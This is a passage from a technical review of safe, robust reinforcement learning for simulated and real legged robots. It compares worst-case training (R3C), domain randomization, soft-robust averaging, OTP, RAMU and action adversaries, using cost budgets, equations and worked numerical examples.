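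On altered bodies, R3C cut the average overshoot from 0.18 to 0.10 with D4PG and from 0.19 to 0.10 with DMPO. It also raised the return by 61 points with D4PG and 154 with DMPO.

Most of the safety gain comes from the worst-case cost. RC, which leaves the return target unchanged, achieved about 92 per cent of R3C's reduction in overshoot with D4PG and 79 per cent with DMPO. R barely reduced overshoot, which was 0.17 with D4PG and 0.19 with DMPO, although its controllers earned 35 and 87 points more reward than plain ones on the altered bodies. It is unclear whether R enforced the cost budget even on the standard robot, because it comes from the 2019 method, which had no such budget, and is described only briefly ("robust return").

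R3C's small safety advantage over RC is harder to explain, because both have the same constraint. R3C also trains controllers to keep earning reward on altered bodies, so its robots may stumble less, and stumbling may cause violations. But the difference is only 0.01 to 0.02, well within the reported spreads of about 0.04 to 0.05, so it may be chance. The gap between R3C and plain training is much larger. The D4PG ranges still overlap (0.127 to 0.233 for plain training and 0.051 to 0.149 for R3C), but a second algorithm shows almost the same drop, which makes the result more credible.

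On the cartpole with altered pole mass, Mankowitz and colleagues found that the robust versions' lead in penalized return was largest for the bigger changes in mass. They took this as evidence of far fewer violations. That is plausible given the averages above, but the plot alone can't establish it, because penalized return can also rise through better performance without fewer violations.

An overshoot of 0.10 is still large, because the budget in five of the six tasks is only 0.1 or 0.115. In those tasks, exceeding the budget by 0.10 means incurring about twice the permitted cost, and plain training's 0.18 would mean nearly three times. The quadruped, which has a budget of 0.7, could account for part of the average overshoot but not most of it. If each violation costs 1, the average cost per step cannot exceed 1, so the quadruped can overshoot by at most 0.3. If the tasks are weighted equally,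 the other five must then still overshoot by at least 0.06 on average, more than half their budgets. R3C roughly halved the excess cost on these bodies, but on average its controllers were still clearly unsafe by the study's own standard.

Many of the tests fell outside the training range, which probably explains some of the excess. The averages combine these tests with the ones inside the range, so they do not show whether R3C failed mostly on torsos of 0.57 or also on thighs of 0.19. Failures mostly on the torsos would suggest a poor choice of training bodies, while failures on the thighs too would suggest a problem with the method.

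### What the comparison leaves out

The study has no domain-randomization baseline, so although the results show that training on three bodies is safer than training on one, they don't show that taking the worst of the three is better than just training on all of them. In 2019 the researchers tested whether robust controllers do better because they learn from more data. They gave ordinary controllers three times as many training episodes, all on the standard robot, which did not help and sometimes hurt. They also ran a small comparison with domain randomization, but only for reward.

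SR3C comes closest to filling the gap, because its critics use the same next states as R3C's but average at least some of the resulting estimates. Its overshoot of 0.12 and return of 723 are close to R3C's figures. The implications depend on how SR3C treats cost, and the paper is ambiguous about this. The table of algorithms describes SR3C as soft-robust in return and robust in the constraint, so it would average the return estimates and keep the highest cost estimate. But in the description of the training procedure, soft-robust controllers take the average, with no exception for cost.

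In the worked example, the average return estimate is 44.67. SR3C's combined value would be 29.38 with the highest cost and 34.66 with the average cost of 5.33, which coincidentally equals RC's value. If the table is right, the study never tested training on average cost, and SR3C's result only confirms that the treatment of return has little effect on safety. If SR3C did average both, its result would suggest that taking the worst cost adds very little, since 0.12 and 0.10 are within each other's spread.

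Independent tests could settle such questions, but later benchmarks have not always included R3C. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) brought 17 robust reinforcement learning algorithms into one software library. It includes two methods for robust training with a cost limit, RAMU (Queeney and Benosman) and SPiDR, but not R3C.

### Unused budget on the walker

On the walker with altered thighs, the robust controllers of Mankowitz and colleagues had the opposite problem from the average overshoot. Their learning curves show a cost far below the budget of 0.1. Some margin is intended, because a controller that just meets the budget on one body would exceed it on a worse one. But a margin this large suggests that the controllers were more cautious than the thighs in the training set required, and that a faster gait might also have been safe.

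The training rule can produce such a gap in at least two ways. The first is rectangularity, which lets the thigh change at every step. For example, a gait might have two alternating phases, where a short thigh leads to a violation in a fifth of the first phases and none of the second, and a normal thigh leads to one in a fifth of the second phases and none of the first. Either walker has an average cost of 0.1 per step, which exactly meets the budget. The worst-case estimate is 0.2, because it combines the short thigh in the first phase with the normal thigh in the second. The multiplier keeps rising until this estimate falls to 0.1, and by then a real walker with either thigh may have a cost of only 0.05.

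Estimation error could widen the gap. If three cost estimates are each correct on average but noisy, the highest will usually be too high. The critic learns from the inflated target and passes the error on to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.99, an upward error of 0.01 in every target raises the estimated total cost by about 1, a tenth of the walker's discounted budget of about 10. The error is probably smaller when the three next states are close together, because the same network estimates the cost of all three and its errors are similar.

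Retuning the budget would not easily fix this. A looser budget in training would let the walker with altered thighs use some of its spare allowance, but the average over the six tasks already exceeds the budget by 0.10, and loosening the budget would probably increase that excess. The safety margin from worst-case training depends on how much the training simulators differ and how well the critics have learned, and the designer can't tell from either how far the real robot will be from the standard one.

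## Training on the average of many simulators

Domain randomization also trains on simulators with altered bodies, but it optimizes average performance across them instead of the worst case. Mankowitz and colleagues left it out of their constrained experiments, although roboticists use it far more widely than worst-case training. *SHOES* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning legged robots on their own hardware, calls it a standard way to move a controller from a simulator to a real robot.

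### Averages over whole episodes

With a safety limit, the method becomes constrained domain randomization. The designer chooses which physical parameters to vary, such as thigh length and floor friction, and a probability distribution μ over their values. Write ξ for one draw from μ and $p_\xi$ for the dynamics of a simulator with those values. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, state the problem as

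$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_r(\pi,p_\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_c(\pi,p_\xi)\big]\le B.$$

Both expectations are taken over the simulators, so the policy has to stay within the budget on average across them, not in each one.

The program draws a batch of parameter values from the distribution μ, the designer's guess about the real robot before anyone has tested it. It builds a simulator for each value and runs the current policy in all of them at once. An ordinary constrained algorithm then uses the pooled episodes to update the policy, the critics and the multiplier as if all the data came from one environment.

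### Averages at every step

Soft-robust training also replaces the worst case with an average, and Queeney and colleagues note that the name has been applied to domain randomization too. But the two procedures differ. Under domain randomization, the agent typically spends a whole episode in one altered body. In soft-robust training, the agent may act only in the nominal simulator, and the averaging happens in the Bellman target. If simulator *i* would produce the next state $s'_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the cost target is

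$$y_c=c+\gamma\sum_i w_i\,V_c(s'_i).$$

The approach goes back to *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2018), which proposed it as a less cautious alternative to worst-case training. In the paper's example, an agent can either found a startup, which may make a fortune or go bankrupt, or live modestly as a schoolteacher. A worst-case agent always teaches, while a soft-robust agent also gives weight to the startup's chance of success. The designer controls the degree of caution by choosing how much weight each set of dynamics gets. Putting all the weight on the nominal dynamics gives ordinary training, and shifting it towards bad dynamics moves the result towards the worst case. The method had rewards but no cost budget.

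Derman and colleagues define their objective as an average of whole-run rewards, as domain randomization does, and then treat it as equal to the reward under averaged transition probabilities. In general the two are equal only if the dynamics are redrawn at every time step, whereas a real robot's legs stay the same throughout a run.

In an invented example, a steady robot stumbles on the next step with probability 0.1 if it has body A and 0.9 if it has body B. A stumbling robot recovers with probability 0.5 in either body, and every step spent stumbling incurs a cost of 1. In the long run, body A stumbles on 17 per cent of steps and body B on 64 per cent. Domain randomization averages the costs of the two bodies, which gives 0.40. Soft-robust training averages the transition probabilities first, so the chance of a stumble is 0.5 and the cost is 0.50. The same policy therefore meets a budget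 of 0.45 under domain randomization but exceeds it under soft-robust training.

The difference can also go the other way. Suppose one body always slips, the other never does, and two slips in a row cause a fall. Half of the robots then fall within two steps, but averaging step by step gives a one-in-four chance of a fall. SR3C, the soft-robust method in the 2020 experiments, averages step by step, so its results don't show how domain randomization would have performed.

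### How an average can hide violations

Suppose the budget is 100 and the real robot is equally likely to have either of two dynamics. The policy incurs a cost of 20 under the first and 160 under the second. The average is 90, so the constraint holds, yet half of the deployed robots exceed the budget by 60. Running more episodes doesn't help, because each robot's dynamics stay the same. Training doesn't correct the problem either, because the multiplier falls when the average is under budget, which allows training to increase the cost further in exchange for reward.

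Averaging can hide a large constraint violation in a rare simulator. If a policy's constraint cost is 20 in nine out of ten simulators, it can be as high as 820 in the tenth before the average reaches 100.

The limit on average cost does restrict how many simulators can have high costs. Costs are never negative, so if the average is at most 100, the policy can cost 200 or more in no more than half of the simulators (Markov's inequality). But to guarantee by the same inequality that the cost exceeds 100 in at most a tenth of them, a designer would have to lower the limit to 10, and there may be no policy that still does the task at that cost.

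As and colleagues give two reasons why constrained domain randomization can underestimate the real cost. It averages over many simulators, and even the best-matched simulator only approximates the real machine. They also saw the method violate its constraints in trials on real robots.

### A separate budget for each simulator

The remedy for the averaging problem is to keep the average reward but enforce the budget in each simulator separately. With *N* simulators, training then uses a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each one:

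$$\min_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_r(\pi,p_i)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\big(J_c(\pi,p_i)-B\big).$$

In the example with costs of 20 and 160, the second multiplier rises until the cost under the second dynamics falls to 100, however low the first cost is. The robust constrained problem has the same requirement, but here the body in each simulator stays fixed for the whole episode, which avoids the extra pessimism of rectangularity.

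The price is reward, as two invented gaits illustrate:

| Gait | Cost on each body | Average cost | Return on each body | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 20, 160 | 90 | 900, 860 | 880 |
| Careful | 10, 95 | 52.5 | 790, 770 | 780 |

When the budget of 100 applies to the average across bodies, training produces the quick gait. A separate budget for each body rules out that gait because it exceeds the second body's budget, and the average return drops by 100. The robot with the first body loses 110 points of return, even though the quick gait was safe for it.

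A controller with memory could recover part of this loss by inferring from its recent movements which body it had. It could then use the quick gait on the first body and the careful gait on the second, for an average return of 835. Strictly speaking, policies under domain randomization should be allowed to depend on the history, according to As and colleagues, who nonetheless use memoryless policies for simplicity.

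Separate budgets are also harder to train with. Each needs its own cost estimate, and a program that draws thousands of bodies may see each one for only an episode or two, which makes the estimates very noisy. A single body on which no policy can meet the budget is enough to spoil training, because its multiplier keeps growing and suppresses reward on every body. An averaged budget can still be met if such bodies are rare. Any policy that meets all the separate budgets also meets the averaged one, so in principle the best policy under the averaged budget earns at least as much average reward.

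### The 2019 comparison without a safety limit

The 2019 study by Mankowitz and colleagues compared worst-case training, soft-robust training and domain randomization, but only on reward. The main experiments used five runs per method, each lasting 30,000 episodes. Soft-robust controllers earned more than ordinary ones in eight of the nine tasks, all but the running cheetah, but did not outperform worst-case controllers. In a wider test on pole-balancing and pendulum tasks, the soft-robust controllers' performance declined as the changes in dynamics grew, while the worst-case controllers held up better.

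The researchers tried domain randomization only on these two tasks. Three copies of the ordinary agent collected data in parallel, one in each of the three simulators in the robust controller's uncertainty set, and the program averaged their critic errors at each update. The worst-case and soft-robust controllers both earned clearly more reward than this agent on the altered bodies. The paper shows the scores only in bar charts.

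The test settings probably favoured the worst-case method. On the pendulum, every test value was larger than the largest training value. The main text describes these values as arm lengths in metres, but the table of settings lists them as ball masses in kilograms. If the largest training value is also the hardest, worst-case training concentrates on the setting closest to the test settings, whereas domain randomization gives that setting only a third of the data. The researchers used the smallest value as the nominal one to show how robust controllers cope with increasingly large changes. When they made the middle or largest value nominal on the pole-balancing task, the ordinary, soft-robust and worst-case controllers performed about equally well.

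Soft-robust training did much better than domain randomization, which is harder to explain because both average over the same three simulators. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that domain randomization merely adds more varied data, while soft-robust training optimizes performance under the average next state. But where the three bodies pass through the same states, a critic that minimizes squared error on pooled data also moves towards the average of its targets, so the two critics should learn similar values there. The gap may come from the states that only altered bodies reach, or from details of the implementation. The experiments cover only two tasks with three fixed bodies each, so they are weak evidence about the randomization that roboticists use, which usually draws values from continuous ranges.

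### Legged robots with explicit limits

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) combined randomization with explicit constraints to control real legged robots. They trained a separate controller for each of seven robots, six with four legs and one with two, and imposed 11 constraints. Six limit how often something undesirable happens, such as a joint leaving its preferred range or the trunk touching the ground. The other five limit averages, such as the average speed at which the feet slide during contact.

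The training simulations randomized sensor noise, motor friction, the gains of the low-level joint controllers, foot position and shape, ground friction and control delay. Some of these varied between episodes and others at every time step. The cost estimates combine data from all these variations, so each limit applies to the average over the randomized robots.

Instead of a multiplier, Kim and colleagues used a *logarithmic barrier*. For each constraint *k* with limit $d_k$, the objective gains a term

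$$\frac{1}{t}\log\big(d_k-J_{c_k}(\pi)\big),$$

which falls steeply as the cost approaches the limit. The constant *t* sets how close the policy can get before the penalty becomes severe. The logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit, as it often does early in training, so the program temporarily raises the limit to slightly above the current cost.

A teacher policy first learns with information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact friction of the ground. A student policy then learns to copy the teacher using the robot's own sensor history, and only the student runs on the real machine. The constraints apply only to the teacher. The student's training objective has no term for constraint violations, so its safety depends on how well it copies the teacher.

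In simulation, all seven controllers satisfied their constraints. Kim and colleagues then recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking with Raibo, one of the four-legged robots, and checked the three constraints that its sensors could measure.

| Constraint | Limit | Cost in simulation | Cost on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
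| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

All three costs were far below the limit. Each cost is an average over joints and time, so 0.007 means that 0.7 per cent of joint readings were outside the preferred range. With 12 joints and a controller that runs 100 times a second, 25 minutes produces about 1.8 million readings. About 12,600 of these would be violations, compared with 45,000 at the limit.

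It is unclear how much of this safety came from randomization, because Kim and colleagues did not train a version without it. The barrier may explain much of the margin. When they replaced it with a penalty method that applies no penalty once a constraint holds, Raibo's simulated joint-angle cost rose from 0.015 to its limit of 0.025. With a barrier that acted only very close to a limit, unwanted body motion reached 0.45, above its limit of 0.35.

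Later work has kept the combination. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) randomizes friction, terrain, link masses and the centre of mass for the two-legged robot Bolt, and adds random pushes and motor delays. Other work adds protection beyond an average budget. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that policies trained without constraints still lead to joint collisions, excessive torque and slipping feet on real robots. Its system passes the policy's output to a model-based controller that handles hard and soft constraints.

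Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would avoid failure over the next several steps, and used it to correct risky actions. They report that this method succeeded more often than PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) with domain randomization under action noise, pushes and changes of terrain. This suggests that randomization alone leaves some avoidable failures. However, the experiment counted failures such as falls, and the PPO baseline had no cost budget, so it does not test a safety limit averaged over simulators.

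### Choosing parameters and ranges

Much of the appeal of constrained domain randomization is that it works with existing constrained algorithms and makes good use of simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel. It can also replace some careful measurement. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, varies joint properties by 50 per cent in either direction to avoid modelling the robot's motors before training.

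A range of that kind is still a guess, and it has to cover the right parameters. In Queeney and Benosman's experiments, training on varied floors did little to prepare a walker for a longer torso. Randomizing every parameter that might matter makes close matches rare. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) notes that the chance of drawing a simulator close to the real system by uniform sampling shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If "close" means within a window one tenth as wide as each range, a single draw succeeds one time in ten with one parameter and one time in a million with six. Randomized controllers have succeeded on real legged robots, which suggests that training often works without such a close match, perhaps because similar bodies need similar gaits. But that success gives little assurance that a controller will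 be safe under a dangerous combination of values that training almost never draws.

Wide ranges also make the task harder. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025), a policy trained with less randomization learned faster and reached a higher final reward. It earned that reward under easier training conditions, so it wouldn't necessarily walk better on the real robot. Kim and colleagues call overly conservative behaviour a well-known problem when a single controller has to cover a broad range of robot bodies.

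When the budget applies to the average cost, the choice of distribution also changes how strict the safety limit is. With a budget of 100, the policy that has a cost of 20 on an easy body and 160 on a hard one passes if a quarter of the simulators have the hard body, because its average cost is 55, but fails if 70 per cent do, because the average rises to 118. A designer who adds easy bodies to broaden the training therefore loosens the limit on the hard ones, even though the budget stays at 100.

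## Simulating bad dynamics from one training environment

Domain randomization and R3C both need a simulator with adjustable physical parameters and a designer who can guess which parameters will differ on the real machine. Some machines have no accurate simulator, and a controller that learns from data recorded on a real robot can't practise on altered versions of that robot, such as one with a longer leg. Two methods avoid these requirements by collecting data in a single environment and then changing the recorded next states to imitate altered dynamics. Queeney and colleagues' Optimal Transport Perturbations (OTP) searches for the most harmful changes, while Queeney and Benosman's Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty (RAMU) samples random changes and gives the bad ones more weight. An older approach, the action adversary, also needs only one environment, but it replaces some of the controller's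 actions with harmful ones during training.

### Changing a recorded step

OTP and RAMU use the same formula. If a coordinate of the state moved from *s* to *s′* in the recorded step, the altered next state is

$$\tilde s' = s+(s'-s)(1+\delta).$$

The factor applies to a coordinate's movement, not its value. Suppose a joint angle moved from 1.00 to 1.10. Increasing that movement by 2 per cent gives 1.00 + 0.10 × 1.02 = 1.102. RAMU allows changes of up to 20 per cent in either direction, which gives values from 1.08 to 1.12. Each coordinate has its own δ, and because δ is a percentage, one setting can work for angles, speeds and forces.

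The critics evaluate the altered state to compute the Bellman targets, but the robot never acts from that state. As with R3C, the critics may therefore have to extrapolate.

The formula also restricts which dynamics the methods can imitate. A coordinate that did not move in the recorded step stays still for any δ, so neither method can represent a push that starts a motionless joint turning. With changes of at most 20 per cent, no coordinate can reverse direction. The formula also allows physically impossible steps, such as a joint travelling further than recorded although it gained less speed. Preparing for such steps may reduce reward without making any real robot safer.

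### How OTP defines nearby dynamics

OTP's uncertainty set contains every distribution over next states whose *optimal transport cost* from the nominal distribution is at most ε. This is the lowest total cost of turning the nominal distribution into the new one by moving probability between states, where moving one unit from $\hat s'$ to $s'$ costs $d(\hat s',s')$. The designer chooses both *d* and ε.

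Queeney and colleagues set the cost of a move to the average of the squared percentage changes. If the state has *n* coordinates and $\delta_i$ is the change applied to the movement of coordinate *i*, as in the formula above, then

$$d(\hat s',s')=\frac{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_n^2}{n}.$$

If the joint angle is the only coordinate, moving it from 1.10 to 1.102 therefore costs 0.02², or 0.0004.

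Optimal transport cost suits physics simulators better than the L1 distance that Russel and colleagues used. A deterministic simulator gives a single next state a probability of 1. If that state is 1.10 under the nominal rule, the L1 distance to a rule that leads to 1.102 is the same as to one that leads to 5, because all the probability has moved in both cases. Optimal transport cost also depends on how far the probability moved.

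### Searching over next states instead of dynamics

The worst-case cost target requires the highest expected future cost under any rule in the set. A direct search would have to cover every probability distribution over a continuous state space. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026), a paper on worst-case expectations, notes that such infinite-dimensional problems are often hard to solve directly, and that a main attraction of optimal transport is an equivalent form that is easier to solve.

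Queeney and colleagues use this to replace the search over distributions with a search over functions *g* that move each recorded next state somewhere else. With $\hat p$ for the nominal dynamics, their theorem states that

$$\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[V_c(s')\big]=\max_{g}\;\mathbb E_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}\big[V_c(g(\hat s'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}\big[d(\hat s',g(\hat s'))\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

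For reward, both maxima become minima. The training program can then estimate the worst case from ordinary recorded data, without sampling from any other dynamics.

The proof replaces the limit on movement with a price. A duality theorem by Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, implies that the left-hand side equals

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb E_{\hat s'\sim\hat p}\Big[\max_{s'}\;V_c(s')-\lambda\big(d(\hat s',s')-\varepsilon\big)\Big].$$

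Here λ is the penalty per unit of movement, separate from the multiplier on the safety cost. With λ fixed, each recorded next state can be treated separately by finding the destination with the highest future cost after subtracting the movement penalty. Queeney and colleagues show that the search over functions leads to the same formula, and conclude that both searches have the same answer.

The theorem has two main assumptions besides rectangularity. The first is that the critics' estimates have finite averages and are semicontinuous (upper for cost, lower for reward), which rules out certain kinds of jumps. Bounded rewards and costs ensure finite averages, and neural-network critics are semicontinuous because they are continuous. The second assumption is that some transport plan attains the worst case, which holds if the next states are confined to a closed and bounded region.

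These assumptions don't quite guarantee the equality, because the worst dynamics may be random. Suppose states range from 0 to 1, the nominal next state is always 0, and moving it to *s′* counts as *s′*² of movement, with expected movement limited to 0.25. The future cost is 100 at state 1 and 0 everywhere else. A rule that moves the next state to 1 a quarter of the time meets the limit and has an expected cost of 25. But a function has to send the one recorded next state to a single destination, which can be no farther away than 0.5, where the cost is 0. The two sides of the theorem are therefore 25 and 0, even though both assumptions hold.

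The gap concerns disturbances that are rare, random and large, so it probably matters little for a robot with altered limbs. A simulated body of fixed dimensions follows a deterministic rule, and the functions cover every such rule in the set when the nominal dynamics are deterministic, as they are in the simulated tasks that Queeney and colleagues used.

### Two networks that find harmful changes

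Solving for the best function at every update would take too long, so OTP trains two small neural networks to approximate it. Each takes the state, the action and the recorded next state, and outputs a percentage change for every coordinate. One network learns changes that lower the estimated future reward, and the other learns changes that raise the estimated future cost. Both have two layers of 64 units, whereas the policy and the critics have three layers of 256.

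Training proceeds as follows:

1. The controller acts in the nominal environment, and the program stores ordinary transitions.
2. The program draws a batch of 256 transitions and adjusts the two networks. The slopes of the critics' estimates indicate which changes in the next state would do most harm.
3. The reward target uses the next state altered by the first network, and the cost target uses the one altered by the second.
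4. The critics and the policy update as in plain constrained training.

OTP changes only the targets, so it works with different constrained algorithms. Queeney and colleagues trained it both with CRPO, which switches between reward and cost updates, and with a Lagrange multiplier.

The experiments limited the average size of a change (the root mean square) to 2 per cent and clipped individual changes at 4 per cent. The theorem applies its limit separately at each state and action, but the networks' limit applies to the average over the replay buffer, so they can concentrate the changes where these do most harm.

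For example, suppose a change of one percentage point raises the cost estimate by 1 on one transition and by 3 on another. Changing both by 2 per cent raises the average estimate by 4. Changing the first by 0.9 per cent and the second by 2.7 per cent meets the same limit but raises the average by about 4.5. This protects the second transition more and the first less. Queeney and colleagues point out that clipping could enforce the limit on every transition, and that exceeding it only adds robustness. Exceeding the limit can also make the controller more cautious, which reduces reward.

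### RAMU's weighted samples

RAMU draws changes at random rather than using networks to search for harmful ones. For each stored transition, it draws five sets of changes, with every coordinate's δ uniformly distributed between −20 and 20 per cent, to produce five altered next states. The critics estimate the future reward and cost at each state, and RAMU combines the five estimates of each quantity into a weighted average.

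To find the weights for cost, the program sorts the estimates from highest to lowest and applies the *Wang transform*, a formula from insurance pricing. The estimate in position *i* out of *n* receives the weight

$$w_i=h\!\left(\tfrac{i}{n}\right)-h\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\right),\qquad h(u)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)+\eta\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The setting η controls the degree of caution. Queeney and Benosman used 0.75.

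Suppose the five cost estimates are 16, 9, 6, 5 and 4. The table compares three ways to combine them.

| Rule | Weight on 16 | on 9 | on 6 | on 5 | on 4 | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8 |
| Wang transform, η = 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 11.1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

If the step has zero cost and the discount factor is 0.99, the cost target is 7.92 with the average, about 11.0 with the Wang transform and 15.84 with the maximum. Setting η to 0 gives the average, and higher values move the result towards the maximum. At η = 1.5, the combined cost is about 13.8. For reward, the program sorts the estimates in the opposite order, so the lowest receives the most weight.

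RAMU therefore lies between soft-robust and worst-case training. The designer can adjust how cautious the training is without changing the range of dynamics. This is not possible with R3C, because the most extreme simulator always determines the target.

### The worst case inside the weighted average

The Wang transform is a *coherent* risk measure when η is at least 0. This means that higher costs never lower the risk, adding a constant to every cost adds the same constant to the risk, and multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number. The risk of a weighted average of two costs also never exceeds the same weighted average of their risks. Any coherent risk measure equals the highest average cost that can be produced by reweighting the possible outcomes within certain limits.

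Suppose the five alterations in the example are the only possibilities and are equally likely. Under the Wang transform, the opponent may shift probability between them but can't give more than 0.46 to any one, 0.69 to any two, 0.84 to any three or 0.94 to any four. The most harmful choice is to give 0.46 to the alteration with a cost of 16, then as much as possible to the next most costly, and so on, which produces the weights in the table. RAMU can find this choice by sorting the estimates, so it doesn't need to train a network to do so.

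Queeney and Benosman prove that this holds for the whole control problem. Write μ for the designer's distribution over dynamics, β for a reweighted version, and $\mathcal U_r$ and $\mathcal U_c$ for the permitted reweightings for reward and cost. RAMU's problem is then equivalent to

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\beta\in\mathcal U_r}\mathbb E_{p\sim\beta}\big[J_r(\pi,p)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\beta\in\mathcal U_c}\mathbb E_{p\sim\beta}\big[J_c(\pi,p)\big]\le B.$$

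The opponent may choose a new reweighting at every state and action, so this is another rectangular problem. Queeney and Benosman also prove that each exact update shrinks the error in the estimates by a factor of γ, as in ordinary worst-case training.

The guarantee is weaker than in the robust constrained problem because the budget applies to an average over dynamics, though a pessimistic one. If the five numbers in the example were total costs under five different dynamics and the budget were 12, the policy would meet the budget with a weighted cost of 11.1, even though its cost under one of the dynamics is 16. The opponent also can't give any weight to dynamics that the designer left out, so if the range is 20 per cent, a change of 25 per cent is ignored however cautious the risk measure is.

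Using five samples weakens the protection a little further, because the weighted average is exact only in the limit of many samples and small samples tend to miss the most extreme outcomes. If the possible cost estimates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exact Wang value would be 0.70. Five samples would give 0.66 on average, and the plain mean would be 0.50. This small loss of protection may not matter much in practice, since Queeney and Benosman saw no meaningful improvement from larger samples.

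### Why a change of 2 per cent can outweigh 20

OTP chooses each change to do harm, whereas RAMU's changes are random, and in a state with many coordinates the helpful ones partly cancel the harmful ones. So although RAMU's disturbances appear much larger than OTP's, they may not be much more harmful.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that changing any coordinate by one percentage point in its harmful direction raises the cost estimate by 1, and an equal change in the other direction lowers it by 1. If OTP's networks find the harmful directions, they change every coordinate by 2 per cent. RAMU draws five random sets of changes and weights them with the Wang transform.

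| Coordinates in the state | Rise in cost estimate with OTP | Average rise with RAMU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 6 |
| 5 (cartpole) | 10 | about 14 |
| 20 | 40 | about 28 |
| 78 (quadruped) | 156 | about 55 |

OTP's effect grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while RAMU's grows with the square root of that number. In this simple model, RAMU is more cautious on the cartpole, and OTP is nearly three times as cautious as RAMU on the quadruped. These ratios are only illustrative, because real cost estimates don't respond equally to every coordinate and OTP's networks may not find the worst direction. They still show that the same percentage can mean very different levels of protection on different robots.

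Queeney and Benosman tested ranges of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent on the running walker and running quadruped. Wider ranges kept the cost within the budget more reliably but reduced the reward. They chose 20 per cent because it improved safety without a meaningful loss of reward. But these results came from robots with altered bodies, so the choice relied on information that a designer without an adjustable simulator would not have.

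### Replacing actions during training

The action adversary comes from work that had no safety limit. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) trained a second policy, the adversary, to minimize the controller's reward. At each step, the adversary's action replaces the controller's with probability α, which they compare to a sudden push. In a second version, the robot always executes a blend of the two actions, which they compare to the robot being heavier or lighter than expected.

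Queeney and Benosman adapted the first version to safety by training the adversary to maximize cost. They set α to 5 per cent, and Queeney and colleagues tested 5 and 10 per cent. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the adversary acts about 50 times at 5 per cent and about 100 times at 10 per cent. It acts at least once in about 40 per cent of ten-step stretches at the lower setting and about 65 per cent at the higher. The controller has to learn to stay far enough from its limits to recover from these actions.

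Tessler and colleagues prove that training against the adversary is a special case of worst-case training over an uncertainty set of dynamics. If an adversary replaces a tenth of the actions, the probability of reaching any group of next states changes by at most 0.1. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes that this approach is closely related to uncertainty sets based on total variation distance, which is the largest such change.

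But the set contains only next states that some action could produce on the standard robot. A longer thigh may lead to a state that no action could reach in one step on the standard walker, in which case the adversary can't reproduce it exactly. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't represent every kind of worst-case disturbance, but they found that it often helped robots whose mass differed from training. Learning to recover from bad actions can therefore carry over to changed bodies.

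The main drawback of adversarial training is that the robot executes the harmful actions. In the quadruped tasks, Queeney and colleagues found that it produced the highest cost during training of the methods they compared, even though the finished controllers had almost no cost once the adversary was removed. OTP had the lowest training cost because its harmful steps exist only in the critics' calculations. The extra violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot they could damage the hardware that the safety limit is supposed to protect.

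The harmful actions also use up part of the cost budget during training. Suppose the budget is 100 violations per episode and each of the adversary's 100 actions causes one. The controller then has no budget left for its own violations. After deployment, when the adversary no longer replaces its actions, it may be more cautious than the budget requires. If each harmful action caused two violations, no policy could meet the budget in training, and CRPO would update the policy only to reduce cost, never to increase reward.

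Tessler and colleagues tested a remedy in which the controller acts undisturbed and the adversary enters only when the critic learns from the stored data. The blended version still got most of its improvement this way, but the version that replaces whole actions lost its benefit unless the adversary also acted while the robot collected data. The tests measured reward, so they don't show whether the same pattern would hold for a safety limit.

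The result raises a doubt about OTP and RAMU, which never expose the controller to bad dynamics during data collection. But part of the adversary's benefit may have come from exploration. Tessler and colleagues found that controllers trained with the adversary outperformed the ordinary baseline even without added exploration noise, so its interventions seem to have added useful variety to the training data. OTP and RAMU can get variety from ordinary noise in the policy. In simulation, both satisfied the constraints on altered bodies more often than plain constrained training.

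An adversary can also be too strong for the task. Tessler and colleagues found that the version that replaces whole actions performed worse than ordinary training on a pole-balancing task. They suggest the interventions may have prevented the controller from learning to balance the pole at all.

### What each method requires

The methods differ in what they require from the training environment, which extra networks they train, and what the designer sets by hand.

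| Method | Altered simulators | Data collection | Extra networks | Main choices made by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3C | one step in each, for every action | normal | none | list of bodies |
| Domain randomization | whole episodes | in altered bodies | none | parameters and their ranges |
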